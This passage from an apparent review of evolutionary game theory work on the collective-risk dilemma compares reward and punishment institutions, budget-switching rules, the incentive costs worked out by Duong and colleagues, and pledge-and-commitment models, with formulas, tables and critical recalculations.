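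The outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies. Without protective cooperators, more than 54 per cent of players must be ordinary cooperators for cooperation to take over, and otherwise everyone ends up defecting. Without ordinary cooperators, and at an effectiveness of 0.9, protective cooperators grow to half the population if they start at about 8 per cent, and die out if they start lower. At an effectiveness of 0.7, they must start at about 12 per cent to avoid dying out. Li and colleagues followed 45,451 starting mixtures at an effectiveness of 0.9, and all but one ended in one of the three stable outcomes. The exception started with only protective cooperators and stayed that way, because in this model a strategy that is absent never appears.

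A more effective safeguard lowers the barrier but cannot remove it. Even one that eliminated all risk would need about 7 per cent protective cooperators to start with, because a lone protective cooperator can't activate it, however effective it is. A higher quorum requires a more effective safeguard. The mixture is stable only if effectiveness exceeds 0.66 with a quorum of three, or 0.83 with a quorum of four.

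A very effective safeguard can also make the outcome worse, because it reduces the danger that gave players a reason to contribute. In Li and colleagues' equations, when a population starts with 90 per cent protective cooperators and 10 per cent defectors, the defectors die out if the safeguard removes half the risk, but grow to half the population if it removes 90 per cent. Defecting in a group of protective cooperators saves a player 0.94 units. It raises her expected loss by 1.5 units with the weaker safeguard, but by only 0.3 with the stronger one. The saving exceeds the added loss once the safeguard removes more than about 69 per cent of the risk.

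Li and colleagues assume an infinite population without exploration, so a population that starts below a barrier never crosses it. In a small population, chance could take protective cooperators past a barrier of 8 per cent, as it does with cooperators in Santos and Pacheco's model. It could also cause cooperation to collapse in a population that is already cooperating.

### Who pays for the institution

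In each of these designs, a contributor can leave the funding to others. The table shows how much less a funder earns than a contributor in the same group who doesn't pay, and when paying would raise the funder's own payoff. Payoffs are in each model's units.

| Design | Funder's disadvantage | When paying raises her own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine and tax | 3 | Never |
| Graduated fine and tax | 0.03 to 4.3 | Never |
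| Elected institution | 3 | Occasionally, if her payment brings in rewards that few others share |
| Shared protection | 0.4 | When her payment completes the quorum and the group includes a defector |

Graduated fines and taxes make the problem of free-riding on the institution small when defectors are rare, which is when the fixed scheme loses its punishers. Couto and colleagues say this solves the problem, but paying the tax still never benefits the person who pays it, so a reasoning player would not pay. Punishers survive because players who imitate others hardly notice a payoff difference of a fraction of a unit.

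Voting does not change the incentive to fund an institution much. Punishers and rewarders in the same position earn the same whichever side wins, and both earn 3 units less than a cooperator. A rewarder who completes the quorum gains from doing so only if the group has at most three contributors, but a group needs six to succeed. In successful groups, cooperators therefore still free-ride on the funders, and exploration has to keep replacing the funders who are lost.

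Shared protection gives players the strongest reason to pay. At an effectiveness of 0.9, a player who completes the quorum in a group with a defector spends 0.4 units and avoids an expected loss of at least 2.7. Funding the safeguard is then a threshold problem like the original dilemma. Each player would prefer others to pay but will pay if the safeguard depends on her.

As in the basic dilemma, though, imitators respond to this incentive only if they can compare themselves with players in other groups.

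## Rewards, punishments and when to switch between them

In the institutions described so far, players had to pay for the rewards and fines themselves. Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, instead assume that an institution with a fixed budget already exists, and ask whether it should reward cooperators or punish defectors. They find that rewards are better at starting cooperation and punishments are better at sustaining it, so the institution should begin with rewards and switch to punishments once enough players cooperate.

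### A fixed budget

Each group of N players has a budget of Nδ, where δ (delta) is the amount available per player. The institution shares a fraction w of the budget equally among the cooperators and uses the rest to fine the defectors equally. One unit spent on fines takes one unit from the defectors. In a group with j cooperators, the amounts per head are

reward for each cooperator = wNδ/j

fine for each defector = (1 − w)Nδ/(N − j)

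In this example, the six players have 100 units each and the institution has 15 units to spend (δ = 2.5). The table shows what each player receives or loses if the budget goes entirely to rewards or entirely to fines.

| Cooperators in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each cooperator | – | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Fine for each defector | 2.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 | – |

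Contributing costs 10 units. A reward covers that cost only for a lone cooperator, and a fine exceeds it only for a lone defector.

This changes a player's best choice when the other five all do the same thing. If none of them contributes, rewards give her 15 units for contributing, so universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. Fines would give her much less reason to contribute, because contributing would save her only 2.5 units. If the other five all contribute, a reward adds only 2.5 units, but a fine would take 15 from her for defecting. Universal cooperation is therefore an equilibrium with fines but not with rewards.

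### Starting cooperation and sustaining it

Góis and colleagues model players who imitate others rather than reason. In one of their main examples, a population of 50 forms groups of ten that need five contributors, and the risk of disaster is 0.5. Their equations give the following values for the coordination barrier and the coexistence point. The budget is in units per player, with an endowment of 100.

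| Budget and policy | Barrier (cooperators out of 50) | Coexistence point |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 18–19 | 26–27 |
| 1 unit, rewards | 14–15 | 28–29 |
| 1 unit, fines | 16–17 | 29–30 |
| 2 units, rewards | none | 30–31 |
| 2 units, fines | 15–16 | 32–33, or near 50 |

With a small budget, rewards and fines both lower the barrier and raise the coexistence point. Rewards lower the barrier more than fines do, while fines raise the coexistence point more.

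The difference becomes much larger when the budget doubles. With rewards of 2 units per player, a lone cooperator collects her group's entire 20 units and finishes 10 units ahead of the defectors, so copying favours her from the start and the barrier disappears. With fines, the same 20 units are spread over nine or ten defectors in each group. A lone cooperator remains about 8 units behind, and copying is about 1.5 times as likely to remove her as to add a second cooperator, compared with 1.65 times without any institution.

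Góis and colleagues say that punishment has little effect on the barrier. Here it lowers the barrier by three players, a modest change compared with removing it.

Fines help more when cooperators are common. Once the population has more than 40 cooperators, the few remaining defectors pay such large fines that copying favours cooperation all the way to 50. Between 33 and 40 cooperators, copying still favours defection, but weakly enough that chance can move the population past 40.

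As a result, the population is usually in the middle with rewards, where cooperators and defectors coexist. With fines, it is mostly near universal cooperation or universal defection, and more often near defection because it rarely gets past the barrier.

### Low and high thresholds

Góis and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold by comparing groups of ten that need three contributors with groups of ten that need seven. The budget was 2.5 units per player, or 25 per group.

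With a threshold of three, rewards clearly do better than fines at low risk. Fines do better only at very high risk, and only marginally. With a threshold of seven, the two perform similarly overall, with fines somewhat ahead. Góis and colleagues call this advantage slight in one place and sizeable in another. Switching between rewards and fines gives the best results at both thresholds, and matters most when the threshold is high and the risk is low.

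The size of the budget explains much of this pattern. Since contributing costs 10 units, a budget of 25 units can cover the full cost for only two or three members of a group. Even with no risk of disaster, rewards would hold the population at 11 or 12 cooperators out of 50. At that level, about four in ten groups would contain at least three contributors, but fewer than one in a thousand would contain seven. Groups that need seven therefore depend much more on the risk of disaster, or on fines, to make the remaining members contribute.

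*The carrot and the stick in climate action*, a plain-language account of the study, recommends concentrating on rewards "instead of tampering with sticks". Rewards are attractive in practice because countries find it hard to punish each other, and Góis and colleagues suggest that finance for developing countries under the Paris Agreement could be the beginning of an institution that rewards. But the model supports this advice less when the threshold is high and most countries must cut their emissions to prevent disaster.

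### The switching rule

Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (*First carrot, then stick*, 2015) worked out when to switch between rewards and punishments in the linear public goods game, using the same fixed budget. Góis and colleagues later showed that this rule also applies to the collective-risk dilemma.

The derivation is simplest for a very large population in which a fraction x of players cooperate. If every group could spend its whole budget on rewards, the average cooperator would receive δ/x, because a budget of δ per player would go to only a fraction x of them. But a share (1 − x)^N of groups contain no cooperators and pay no rewards. Subtracting their unspent budgets gives the average reward, R. The same reasoning applied to defectors gives the average fine, P.

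R = δ[1 − (1 − x)^N] / x

P = δ[1 − x^N] / (1 − x)

The difference in success between cooperators and defectors becomes

fC − fD = b(rΓ − c) + wR + (1 − w)P

The institution can choose only w. If R is larger than P, every unit moved from fines to rewards increases the cooperators' advantage, so the institution should spend everything on rewards. If P is larger, it should spend everything on fines.

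As the fraction of cooperators x rises from 0 to 1, R falls from Nδ to δ, while P rises from δ to Nδ. The formulas are symmetric, so they are equal at x = 1/2. The institution should therefore reward cooperators while they are in the minority and punish defectors once cooperators are in the majority, because a fixed sum has a larger effect per person when it is spread over fewer people. In a population of 50, the switch comes at 25 cooperators.

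The threshold M and the risk r do not affect the switching point because they appear only in b(rΓ − c), which is the same whether the institution spends its budget on rewards or punishments. A larger budget doesn't move it either, since δ multiplies both R and P. All three still affect how much cooperation the policy achieves. Góis and colleagues note that the result could change if the size of the incentive depended on how far a group was from its threshold.

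Choosing the larger incentive at every composition also maximises group achievement in the long run. Imitation and exploration change the number of cooperators by at most one at a time, so a policy that makes every increase as likely as possible and every decrease as unlikely as possible shifts the whole stationary distribution towards cooperation.

An institution that knew each group's composition could do slightly better. When only five of 50 players cooperate, about 31 per cent of groups of ten contain no cooperators, so a rewards policy leaves the budgets of those groups unspent. Fining the defectors in them would add almost one unit to the cooperators' average advantage at a budget of 2.5 units per player.

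The switching point depends on how efficient the two tools are. If each unit spent on punishment takes 1.5 units from defectors, and each unit spent on rewards delivers one, an institution with groups of ten should switch from rewards to punishment when about 40 per cent of players cooperate. If a unit spent on punishment takes only half a unit, the institution should wait until about two-thirds cooperate. The second case may be closer to international agreements, where sanctions are difficult to enforce.

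In the linear game, switching can reduce the budget needed by almost half. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, each member of a group of five can pay 1 unit into a pool that is doubled and shared equally, so contributing leaves her 0.6 units worse off. Rewards alone or fines alone guarantee universal cooperation from any starting point only if the budget is at least 0.6 units per player. With a smaller budget, rewards tend to leave a mixture of cooperators and defectors, while fines can sustain universal cooperation but cannot start it. Switching between the two lowers the budget needed to about 0.31 units per player.

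Rewards can sustain cooperation more easily in the collective-risk dilemma than in the linear game. In the linear game, only the incentive makes contributing worthwhile, so rewards have to keep covering the cost of contributing as more players claim them. In the collective-risk dilemma, once a fair number of players cooperate, the danger of losing everything also helps make contributing worthwhile, and groups can succeed without every member contributing.

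Chen and colleagues also tested the rule on a square grid, where players interact with their neighbours and the institution responds to the share of cooperators in each neighbourhood. With a budget of 0.22 units per player, rewards alone produced scattered cooperators who never displaced the defectors. When the institution switched to fines wherever cooperators had become common, cooperation spread over the whole grid. Using local information worked better than using the average for the entire population. The advantage persisted when players and the institution made errors. These tests did not include a threshold or a collective disaster.

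### Switching too early or too late

An institution may not know exactly how many players cooperate. Góis and colleagues therefore varied the point at which it switches from rewards to punishments, in groups of ten that need three contributors. At low risk, switching late did much less harm than switching early, and never switching was only slightly worse than switching at the best moment. They recommend continuing with rewards when the level of cooperation is uncertain.

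Switching too early reduces the incentive itself by as much as switching too late. With a budget of 2.5 units per player and 30 per cent cooperators, the average reward is 8.2 units and the average fine is 3.6, so an institution that has already switched to fines loses 4.6 units of incentive. At 70 per cent cooperators, the two amounts are reversed, and an institution that still uses rewards loses the same 4.6 units.

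Early and late switches have different consequences because they weaken the incentive at different levels of cooperation. An early switch weakens it while cooperation is still spreading, and may leave the population stuck near universal defection. A late switch weakens it when more than half of the players already cooperate. With a threshold of three, about 96 per cent of groups succeed once half the population cooperates, so the success rate has little room to rise.

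When the risk is high, switching early does slightly less harm than switching late. The danger itself helps cooperation spread, so losing the rewards matters less.

The advice to switch late may not hold for high thresholds, which Góis and colleagues left out of this comparison. If groups need seven contributors out of ten, only about 14 per cent succeed when half the population cooperates, so most of the improvement has to come after the switching point, when fines are the stronger incentive.

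People who can choose between rewards and punishments seem to depart from the rule, which calls for punishment when contributions have risen. According to Chen and colleagues, participants in several experiments rewarded cooperators at first and turned to punishing defectors as contributions fell. Chen and colleagues also report that punishment was generally better than rewards at producing high contributions in these experiments, whereas their model predicts that rewards should be better at preventing complete free-riding.

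Participants in those experiments usually punished or rewarded each other directly, or left the decision to a team leader, so the studies do not test a central institution with a fixed budget. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, cites two meta-analyses in which both rewards and punishments increased cooperation, but finds neither clearly better because individual studies reach opposite conclusions.

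### When players fund the rewards

Chen and colleagues found that charging every player an equal share of the institution's budget did not change their results, because an equal charge leaves the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors unchanged. If only volunteers pay, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model of institutions that punish, the charge does affect relative payoffs.

Sun and colleagues extended that model to rewards. They replaced punishers with "executors", who contribute to the common goal, pay a tax of 3 units and can support any fixed mixture of rewards and fines. The other values stayed the same, so one executor in a group of four is enough to start a local institution. An institution that only rewards gives 30 units to every contributor in the group, including the executor, and one that only punishes takes 30 units from every defector.

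Pure rewards do best among all the mixtures that Sun and colleagues tried, raising group achievement from 56.60 to 99.87 per cent at a risk of 0.2. Most of that gain does not require pure rewards, since group achievement is already above 99 per cent when rewards make up two-fifths of the incentive.

Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage of rewards mainly to a larger gap in incentives between contributors and defectors. Within a single group, however, the gap is always 30 units, whether contributors receive 30 and defectors nothing, or contributors receive nothing and defectors lose 30. Sun and colleagues also suggest that rewards may do better because executors receive them too. They leave this for later work to verify, but the payoffs support it.

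If a population has one executor and everyone else defects, her group misses its threshold and she has 67 units on average before any reward. Defectors in other groups have 80. A reward of 30 raises her total to 97, which is 17 more than they have. Fines leave her at 67. They reduce the three defectors in her group to 50, but nearly all defectors are in other groups and avoid the fine. Copying is therefore 2.3 times as likely to add a second rewarder as to remove the first, but 1.8 times as likely to remove a lone punisher as to add another.

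Rewards also help executors survive once cooperation is established. A cooperator in a group with an executor gets the reward without paying the tax, so she earns 3 units more than the executor. But if her group has no executor, she misses a reward of 30. When all 100 players contribute, executors do better than ordinary cooperators as long as there are fewer than about 53 of them. Above that number, so many groups have an institution that cooperators do better by not paying the tax. The population can therefore settle into a stable mixture of the two. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that the population spends most of its time among combinations of cooperators and executors.

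Punishers have no such protection, so players must keep rediscovering punishment through exploration, whereas rewarders can maintain their numbers through copying. This fits Sun and colleagues' simulations, where the advantage of rewards was clearest when players rarely explored.

A reasoning player would also have a motive to fund rewards. She would prefer somebody else in her group to pay the tax, but if nobody else does, she can spend 3 units and receive 30, whereas a punisher would not gain from paying alone.

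These advantages depend on the institution being local. Sun and colleagues find that local institutions help groups succeed more than a global one does, whatever the level of risk. If a global institution needed 25 funders, as in the punishment model, a lone executor could not secure a reward for herself, so a population of defectors would almost never produce enough funders. Even if it did, cooperators everywhere would receive the same reward as executors without paying the tax, and would gradually replace them.

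### Why the two models reach different conclusions

Góis and colleagues recommend switching to punishment, while Sun and colleagues recommend rewards throughout. They differ mainly because Sun and colleagues' institution has no budget constraint. It pays each contributor 30 units whether the group has one contributor or four, and whether one member has paid the tax or all have.

A single tax of 3 units can therefore trigger rewards worth 120. In the stable mixture of cooperators and executors, an average group would collect about 6 units in tax, enough to start the institution but only a small part of the roughly 114 units it would pay out. Each player would end up with around 117 units, more than the 100 she started with, even though reaching the common goal only prevents a loss.

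Under Góis and colleagues' fixed budget, rewards become less effective as cooperation spreads because more players have to share them. Sun and colleagues use fixed payments, which don't shrink as more players cooperate, so this reason for switching away from rewards disappears. They attribute their different conclusion to the unconstrained budget.

The missing constraint explains why there is no need to switch, but it does not by itself make rewards better than fines. Suppose an outside institution with unlimited money either gave every cooperator 30 units or fined every defector 30. Both policies would increase fC − fD by 30, whatever the composition of the population, so players who copy others according to payoff differences would behave the same way under either. Rewards do better in Sun and colleagues' model because the players have to start the institution themselves, and a player who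 starts one that rewards is certain to benefit from it.

The results therefore apply to different situations. If an institution already has a limited budget, the fixed-budget model favours switching between rewards and punishments. If volunteers must set up the institution and can obtain large rewards at little cost, rewards alone are enough. Such rewards are hard to obtain, and although an outside sponsor might provide them, the main question is then whether the sponsor is willing to pay.

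### Payments limited by the funds raised

Sun and colleagues also tested a more realistic version in which payments depend on the tax collected. The institution multiplies the tax by an enhancement factor, then either shares it among the contributors as rewards or uses it to fine the defectors. The table compares the results for local institutions.

| Size of payments | Risk | Success with rewards | Success with fines | Difference |
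|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 units per player | 0.20 | 99.87% | 56.60% | 43 points |
| Tax collected × 1.4 | 0.35 | 84.70% | 52.56% | 32 points |
| Tax collected × 3 | 0.35 | 92.75% | 72.33% | 20 points |

Rewards still work better than fines when payments depend on the funds raised, but the difference is smaller. Groups then fail three to four times as often under fines as under rewards, compared with more than 300 times as often when payments are fixed.

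This comparison probably understates the effect of the budget constraint, because the risk is also higher in the last two rows. That risk, 0.35, exceeds the critical value of about 0.23, so a population past the coordination barrier could sustain some cooperation even without an institution. Sun and colleagues report that with a risk of 0.2 and an enhancement factor of 2, group achievement is close to zero for every mixture of rewards and fines.

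The first executor's payoffs again help explain the results. She spends 13 units, 10 on contributing and 3 on the tax. With an enhancement factor of 3, she gets 9 units back as a reward and remains 4 behind the defectors. With a factor of 2 she gets 6 back and is 7 behind, and with a factor of 1.4 she is almost 9 behind. Only a factor above 4.3 would put her ahead. Funding rewards is still better for her than funding fines, which would leave her about 13 units behind most defectors.

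Free-riding on the institution is again a problem. In a group where all four members contribute, an executor's tax of 3 units becomes 9 at an enhancement factor of 3, and this is split equally among the four. She gets 2.25 units back, so paying the tax leaves her 0.75 units worse off. At a factor of 1.4 she loses 1.95. A punisher in the same group would lose the full 3 units. Funding rewards is therefore a linear public goods game among the contributors, in which each would prefer to let the others pay.

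Limited funds also restore the reason to switch from rewards to fines as more members contribute. If a group has one executor and an enhancement factor of 3, the institution has 9 units to spend. When the executor is the only contributor, she can receive a reward of 9, whereas each defector would be fined only 3. When three members contribute, each can receive a reward of only 3, whereas the one remaining defector would be fined 9.

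Sun and colleagues do not test a policy that takes advantage of this. Their executors use the same mixture of rewards and fines whatever the population does, and Sun and colleagues leave mixtures that change over time to future work. They found that pure rewards were best among fixed mixtures, but switching might do better.

The elected institutions in *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* can switch from rewards to fines, but this depends on a vote rather than on how many players cooperate. They may therefore use rewards when most members already contribute, or fines when almost nobody does.

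## How large an incentive is needed, and what it costs

Suppose that an outside institution, instead of dividing a fixed budget, pays θ (theta) to every cooperator or takes θ from every defector. Either way, the difference in success becomes

fC − fD = b(rΓ − c) + θ

For players who imitate, this works like a cut in the cost of contributing from cb to cb − θ.

### Sustaining a mixture

In a very large population, cooperation becomes sustainable once cooperators do better than defectors at the peak of the pivotal probability Γ. This requires

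θ > b(c − rΓmax)

where Γmax is the height of the peak. The table gives this minimum for an endowment of 100 units, a contribution of 10 and a threshold of half the group.

| Risk r | N = 6 | N = 12 | N = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | none | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 4.2 |

Raising the risk by ten percentage points reduces the incentive needed by about 3.5 units in groups of six but only 1.2 units in groups of 48, because Γ has a lower peak in larger groups.

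An incentive just above the minimum achieves little. For groups of six at a risk of 0.2, with an incentive of 3.1 units, the coordination barrier and the coexistence point nearly coincide at 40 per cent cooperators, where fewer than half of all groups reach the threshold. Larger incentives move the two points apart. The last two columns below show what the institution spends per member of the population at the coexistence point, if each unit of reward or fine costs one unit to deliver.

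| Incentive θ | Barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that succeed | Average payoff before incentives | Bill for rewards | Bill for fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 69% | 88.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% | 90.9 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 95% | 91.7 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | none | 1 | 100% | 90.0 | 10 | 0 |

Removing the barrier completely requires an incentive of θ = cb, here 10 units, at any level of risk, because a lone cooperator cannot meet a threshold M greater than 1. The same incentive then leads to universal cooperation.

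That is more cooperation than the groups need. When all six members contribute and three would have been enough, three contributions are wasted, so the average payoff falls from the second-to-last row to the last. Before incentives are counted, the average payoff is highest at θ = cb(1 − 1/N), or 8.3 units for groups of six. A pivotal contribution saves an expected rb for each of the N members, but the contributor's own advantage includes only one of those savings, so the incentive has to make up for the other N − 1. Neither the risk nor the threshold appears in the formula for θ, although both affect how much cooperation the incentive produces.

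### Making universal cooperation prevail

In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) set a different target for a small population. They ask how large θ must be for the whole population to cooperate at once for a given share of the time. They assume that players explore so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. As a result, nearly all the time, either all players cooperate or all defect.

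Under the Fermi rule, a step towards cooperation is e^(β(fC − fD)) times as likely as a step away from it, with θ included in the payoff difference. A population that changes from all defectors to all cooperators has to pass through every mixed composition, and these factors multiply along the way. Over the long run, universal cooperation therefore lasts e^(β(Z − 1)(θ + Δ)) times as long as universal defection, where Δ is the average of fC − fD without the incentive over all Z − 1 mixed compositions. For everyone to cooperate at least a share q of the time, the incentive must satisfy

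θ ≥ ln(q/(1 − q)) / (β(Z − 1)) − Δ

For targets above one half, the first term shrinks as selection becomes stronger, because players then respond more reliably to a small advantage. (Duong and colleagues state the reverse, which does not follow from their formula.)

They leave Δ as a sum, but it has a simple form in the collective-risk dilemma. A cooperator's group succeeds if at least M − 1 of her N − 1 partners contribute, while a defector's group needs at least M. Add up the probability of each number of contributing partners over all the mixed compositions. Each number from M upwards contributes Z/N to a defector's total. For a cooperator, each number from M − 1 upwards contributes the same, except that the case in which all her partners contribute adds only (Z − N)/N. The two totals are

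cooperator: (N − M)Z/N + (Z − N)/N

defector: (N − M)Z/N

The threshold M cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving (Z − N)/N. Multiplying this by the risk, dividing by the Z − 1 compositions and subtracting the cost of contributing gives

Δ = b[r(Z − N) / (N(Z − 1)) − c]

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, prove a similar result for public goods games whose multiplication factor depends on the number of contributors. The long-run share of cooperators depends only on the factor that applies when the whole group contributes, so if the factor jumps at a threshold, the position of the threshold does not affect that share.

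The next table shows the formula's results for a population of 20 with β = 10 (payoffs measured in endowments) and a target of 90 per cent. These values follow from the expression for Δ and the bound given by Duong and colleagues, who do not report the values themselves.

| Risk r | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | none | 6.4 |

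At a risk of 0.9, groups of five need no incentive, since everyone already cooperates more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Groups of ten need 6.4 units, or 0.064 of an endowment, because without an incentive everyone defects more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The incentive needed also depends heavily on the intensity of selection, β. At β = 1, groups of five would need about 7.4 units at the same risk.

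If one group contains the whole population, Δ = −cb, so the incentive must cover the full cost of contributing and a little more.

### Why the threshold matters for one target and not the other

A mixture of cooperators and defectors can last only if cooperators do better than defectors at some level of cooperation. Whether they do depends on the height of Γ's peak, which varies with the threshold. In groups of six at a risk of 0.2, the minimum incentive is 3.1 units if three must contribute, 1.8 if two or five must, and zero if all six must.

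For universal cooperation to prevail, the incentive has to outweigh the defectors' advantage over the whole range of compositions, and that advantage depends on the area under Γ. In a very large population the area is always 1/N, because if the fraction of cooperators is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, all N possible numbers of contributing partners, from 0 to N − 1, are equally likely. A higher threshold moves the curve to the right and may change its shape, but not its area. The minimum incentive for groups of six at a risk of 0.2 is therefore 6.7 units at every threshold.

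The results here depend heavily on the assumption that players rarely explore. Duong and colleagues' main example has a population of 20, playing in groups of five that need two contributors. Without an incentive, at a risk of 0.9 and β = 10, copying pulls the population towards a mixture with 11 or 12 cooperators. Solving the model for these values shows that the population takes about 25,000 turns on average to move by chance from 12 cooperators to 20. If players explored on 1 per cent of turns, they would explore about 250 times in that period, and the population would stay near the mixture instead of becoming uniform.

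Staying there would do little harm, because about 94 per cent of groups succeed when 12 of the 20 players cooperate. Universal cooperation is therefore a questionable target for this game. In groups of ten that need five contributors, at the same risk, a mixture of cooperators and defectors can persist without any incentive, even though the bound is 6.4 units. An institution that wants groups to reach their threshold, and can help them past the barrier, may need to spend much less than the bound suggests.

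### What the institution spends

Duong and colleagues compare three schemes. The institution can reward every cooperator, fine every defector, or use whichever is cheaper for the current mix of cooperators and defectors. If rewards and fines are equally efficient, the mixed scheme switches from rewards to fines when half the players cooperate, as under a fixed budget. All three schemes have the same effect on behaviour and differ only in cost. The mixed scheme never costs more than the others because it always uses the cheaper incentive.

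The cost of an incentive is the total spending from when a new strategy appears in a uniform population until the population is uniform again. This total is averaged over the two possible starting points, weighted by how often each occurs in the long run.

When selection is very weak, rewards and fines cost the same, and their cost rises in proportion to θ. In a population of 20, the mixed scheme then costs 62 per cent less than either. When selection is very strong and θ is large enough that cooperators do better than defectors whatever the mix of the two, rewards cost 19 times as much as fines in that population. This is because a single defector typically appears among 19 cooperators and soon copies one of them. Until then, the institution pays for either 19 rewards or one fine per turn.

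Between these extremes, the total cost can fall as the incentive grows. Duong, Durbac and Han (2022), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, had already proved for simpler games that the shape of the cost curve changes at a critical intensity of selection. The payoff difference is the same at every composition in those games but varies in the collective-risk dilemma, so they computed the curves for this game numerically, at risks of 0.01, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The cost rises steadily with θ under weak selection, but under strong selection it can rise, drop sharply and then rise again. For all three schemes, the drop is more pronounced at higher risk.

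Recalculating their example at a risk of 0.9 and β = 10 shows how large the drop can be. All costs are totals for one episode, in hundredths of an endowment.

| Incentive θ | Average length of an episode | Rewards | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 turns | 103,000 | 56,000 |
| 10 | 116 turns | 20,000 | 3,300 |
| 20 | 36 turns | 13,600 | 940 |
| 30 | 26 turns | 14,600 | 840 |

The mixed scheme costs almost the same as fines here, because cooperators are nearly always in the majority.

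In this example, costs fall mainly because a larger incentive shortens the episodes in which cooperators and defectors coexist. With a small incentive, a defector who appears among cooperators can lead to a lasting mixture of the two, and the institution keeps paying until chance ends it. A larger incentive makes the mixture less stable or removes it. Higher risk makes the mixture more stable, which explains why the drop in costs is then larger. Duong and colleagues suggest that costs fall because many players switch to cooperation, but that cannot be the main reason here, since everyone already cooperates more than 99.9 per cent of the time without any incentive.

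Total costs can therefore mislead. With an incentive of 2 units, rewards cost about 120 units per episode at a risk of 0.01 and 103,000 at a risk of 0.9. But episodes at the lower risk last about 40 turns and nearly always end with everyone defecting, while at the higher risk most groups succeed for thousands of turns. The cost per turn is about 3 units at the lower risk and 26 at the higher. Cost per turn, or per successful group, would be a better guide for an institution choosing a policy.

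### What the bill leaves out

The sum covers only mixed populations, so its largest omission is the rewards that the institution pays while everybody cooperates. Paying 20 cooperators 10 units each costs 200 units per turn. If a player explores once in 10,000 turns, the institution pays about 2 million units in rewards between episodes, a hundred times the 20,000 it pays during one. Fines cost nothing between episodes because there is nobody to fine.

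The institution could suspend rewards whenever everyone cooperates. Players who only imitate would not react, because they would have no defector to copy, but real contributors might well notice that the payments had stopped. In *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2024) study a related scheme for simpler games, where the institution pays rewards only while the number of cooperators is below a cut-off. They prove that, for the lowest possible cut-off, the cost never falls as the incentive grows, so the smallest incentive that meets the target is also the cheapest.

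Monitoring is also free in these models. The institution knows how many players cooperate and who they are, though Duong and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge might be expensive in practice. Their efficiency factor for each tool can represent a cost that grows with every payment or fine, but not fixed costs such as inspectors or courts. This omission favours fines, which appear almost free once everyone complies, even though players comply only because they expect the institution to catch them if they don't.

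Counting only the institution's spending also leaves out how the incentives affect the players' payoffs. A reward that costs the institution one unit and gives a player one unit leaves total wealth unchanged, whereas a fine that costs one unit to impose and takes one from a defector reduces it by two. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, therefore maximise the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. They analyse the linear public goods game and a two-player game in which one player can pay to benefit the other. The incentive that is best for welfare often differs from the cheapest one that meets a target for cooperation. When rewards and fines are equally efficient, rewards produce more welfare unless nearly all the money is lost before it reaches the players. By their formula, rewards do better in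 a population of 20 if at least about 12 per cent of the spending reaches the players.

This result also covers only mixed populations. If half of the money spent on rewards is lost, giving each cooperator 10 units costs 20, and the waste continues for as long as everyone cooperates, whereas fines would then cost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues also add up welfare over a whole episode, so a slow return to a uniform population can score better than a quick one merely because it lasts longer. Their preference for rewards is convincing when little money is lost in delivery, but the 12 per cent figure is probably much too favourable to rewards over the long run.

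## Pledges and prior commitments

Rewards and fines require money and a way to find out who contributed. Players can also try to coordinate beforehand by saying what they will do. A free pledge is an announcement that a player can break without penalty, like most published emissions targets or the safety promises of AI companies. A commitment carries a penalty for breaking it. A signal is any visible act that others can respond to, whether or not it promises anything.

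### Agreements with compensation

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2016), in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, modelled commitments that the players arrange themselves. Before the game, some players propose an agreement to contribute, and these proposers share the cost of setting it up. If at least F players sign, counting the proposers, the project goes ahead. Otherwise, the proposers call it off and everyone gets nothing. A signatory who fails to contribute pays compensation to the proposers.

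| Strategy | Proposes? | Signs? | Contributes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer (one type for each F) | Yes | Yes | If at least F members sign |
| Contributor | No | Yes | Always |
| Refuser | No | No | Never |
| Fake signatory | No | Yes | Never |
| Commitment free-rider | No | Yes | Only under an agreement |

The underlying game is a linear public goods game with no threshold or risk of disaster. Each contribution is 1 unit, and a factor φ (phi) multiplies the pool.

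Han and colleagues work out when proposers hold their own against each kind of defector. Their test is whether a single proposer is more likely to take over a large population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of proposers. With ε (epsilon) for the set-up cost, κ (kappa) for the compensation and Hn for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the conditions are

against commitment free-riders: ε ≤ (φ − 1) / HN

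against fake signatories: κ ≥ (N − φ + εHN) / (N × HN−1)

against refusers: ε ≤ (φ + F − N − 1) / (HN − HF−1)

The sums appear because k proposers in a group each pay ε/k, and the test adds up the results for every possible k.

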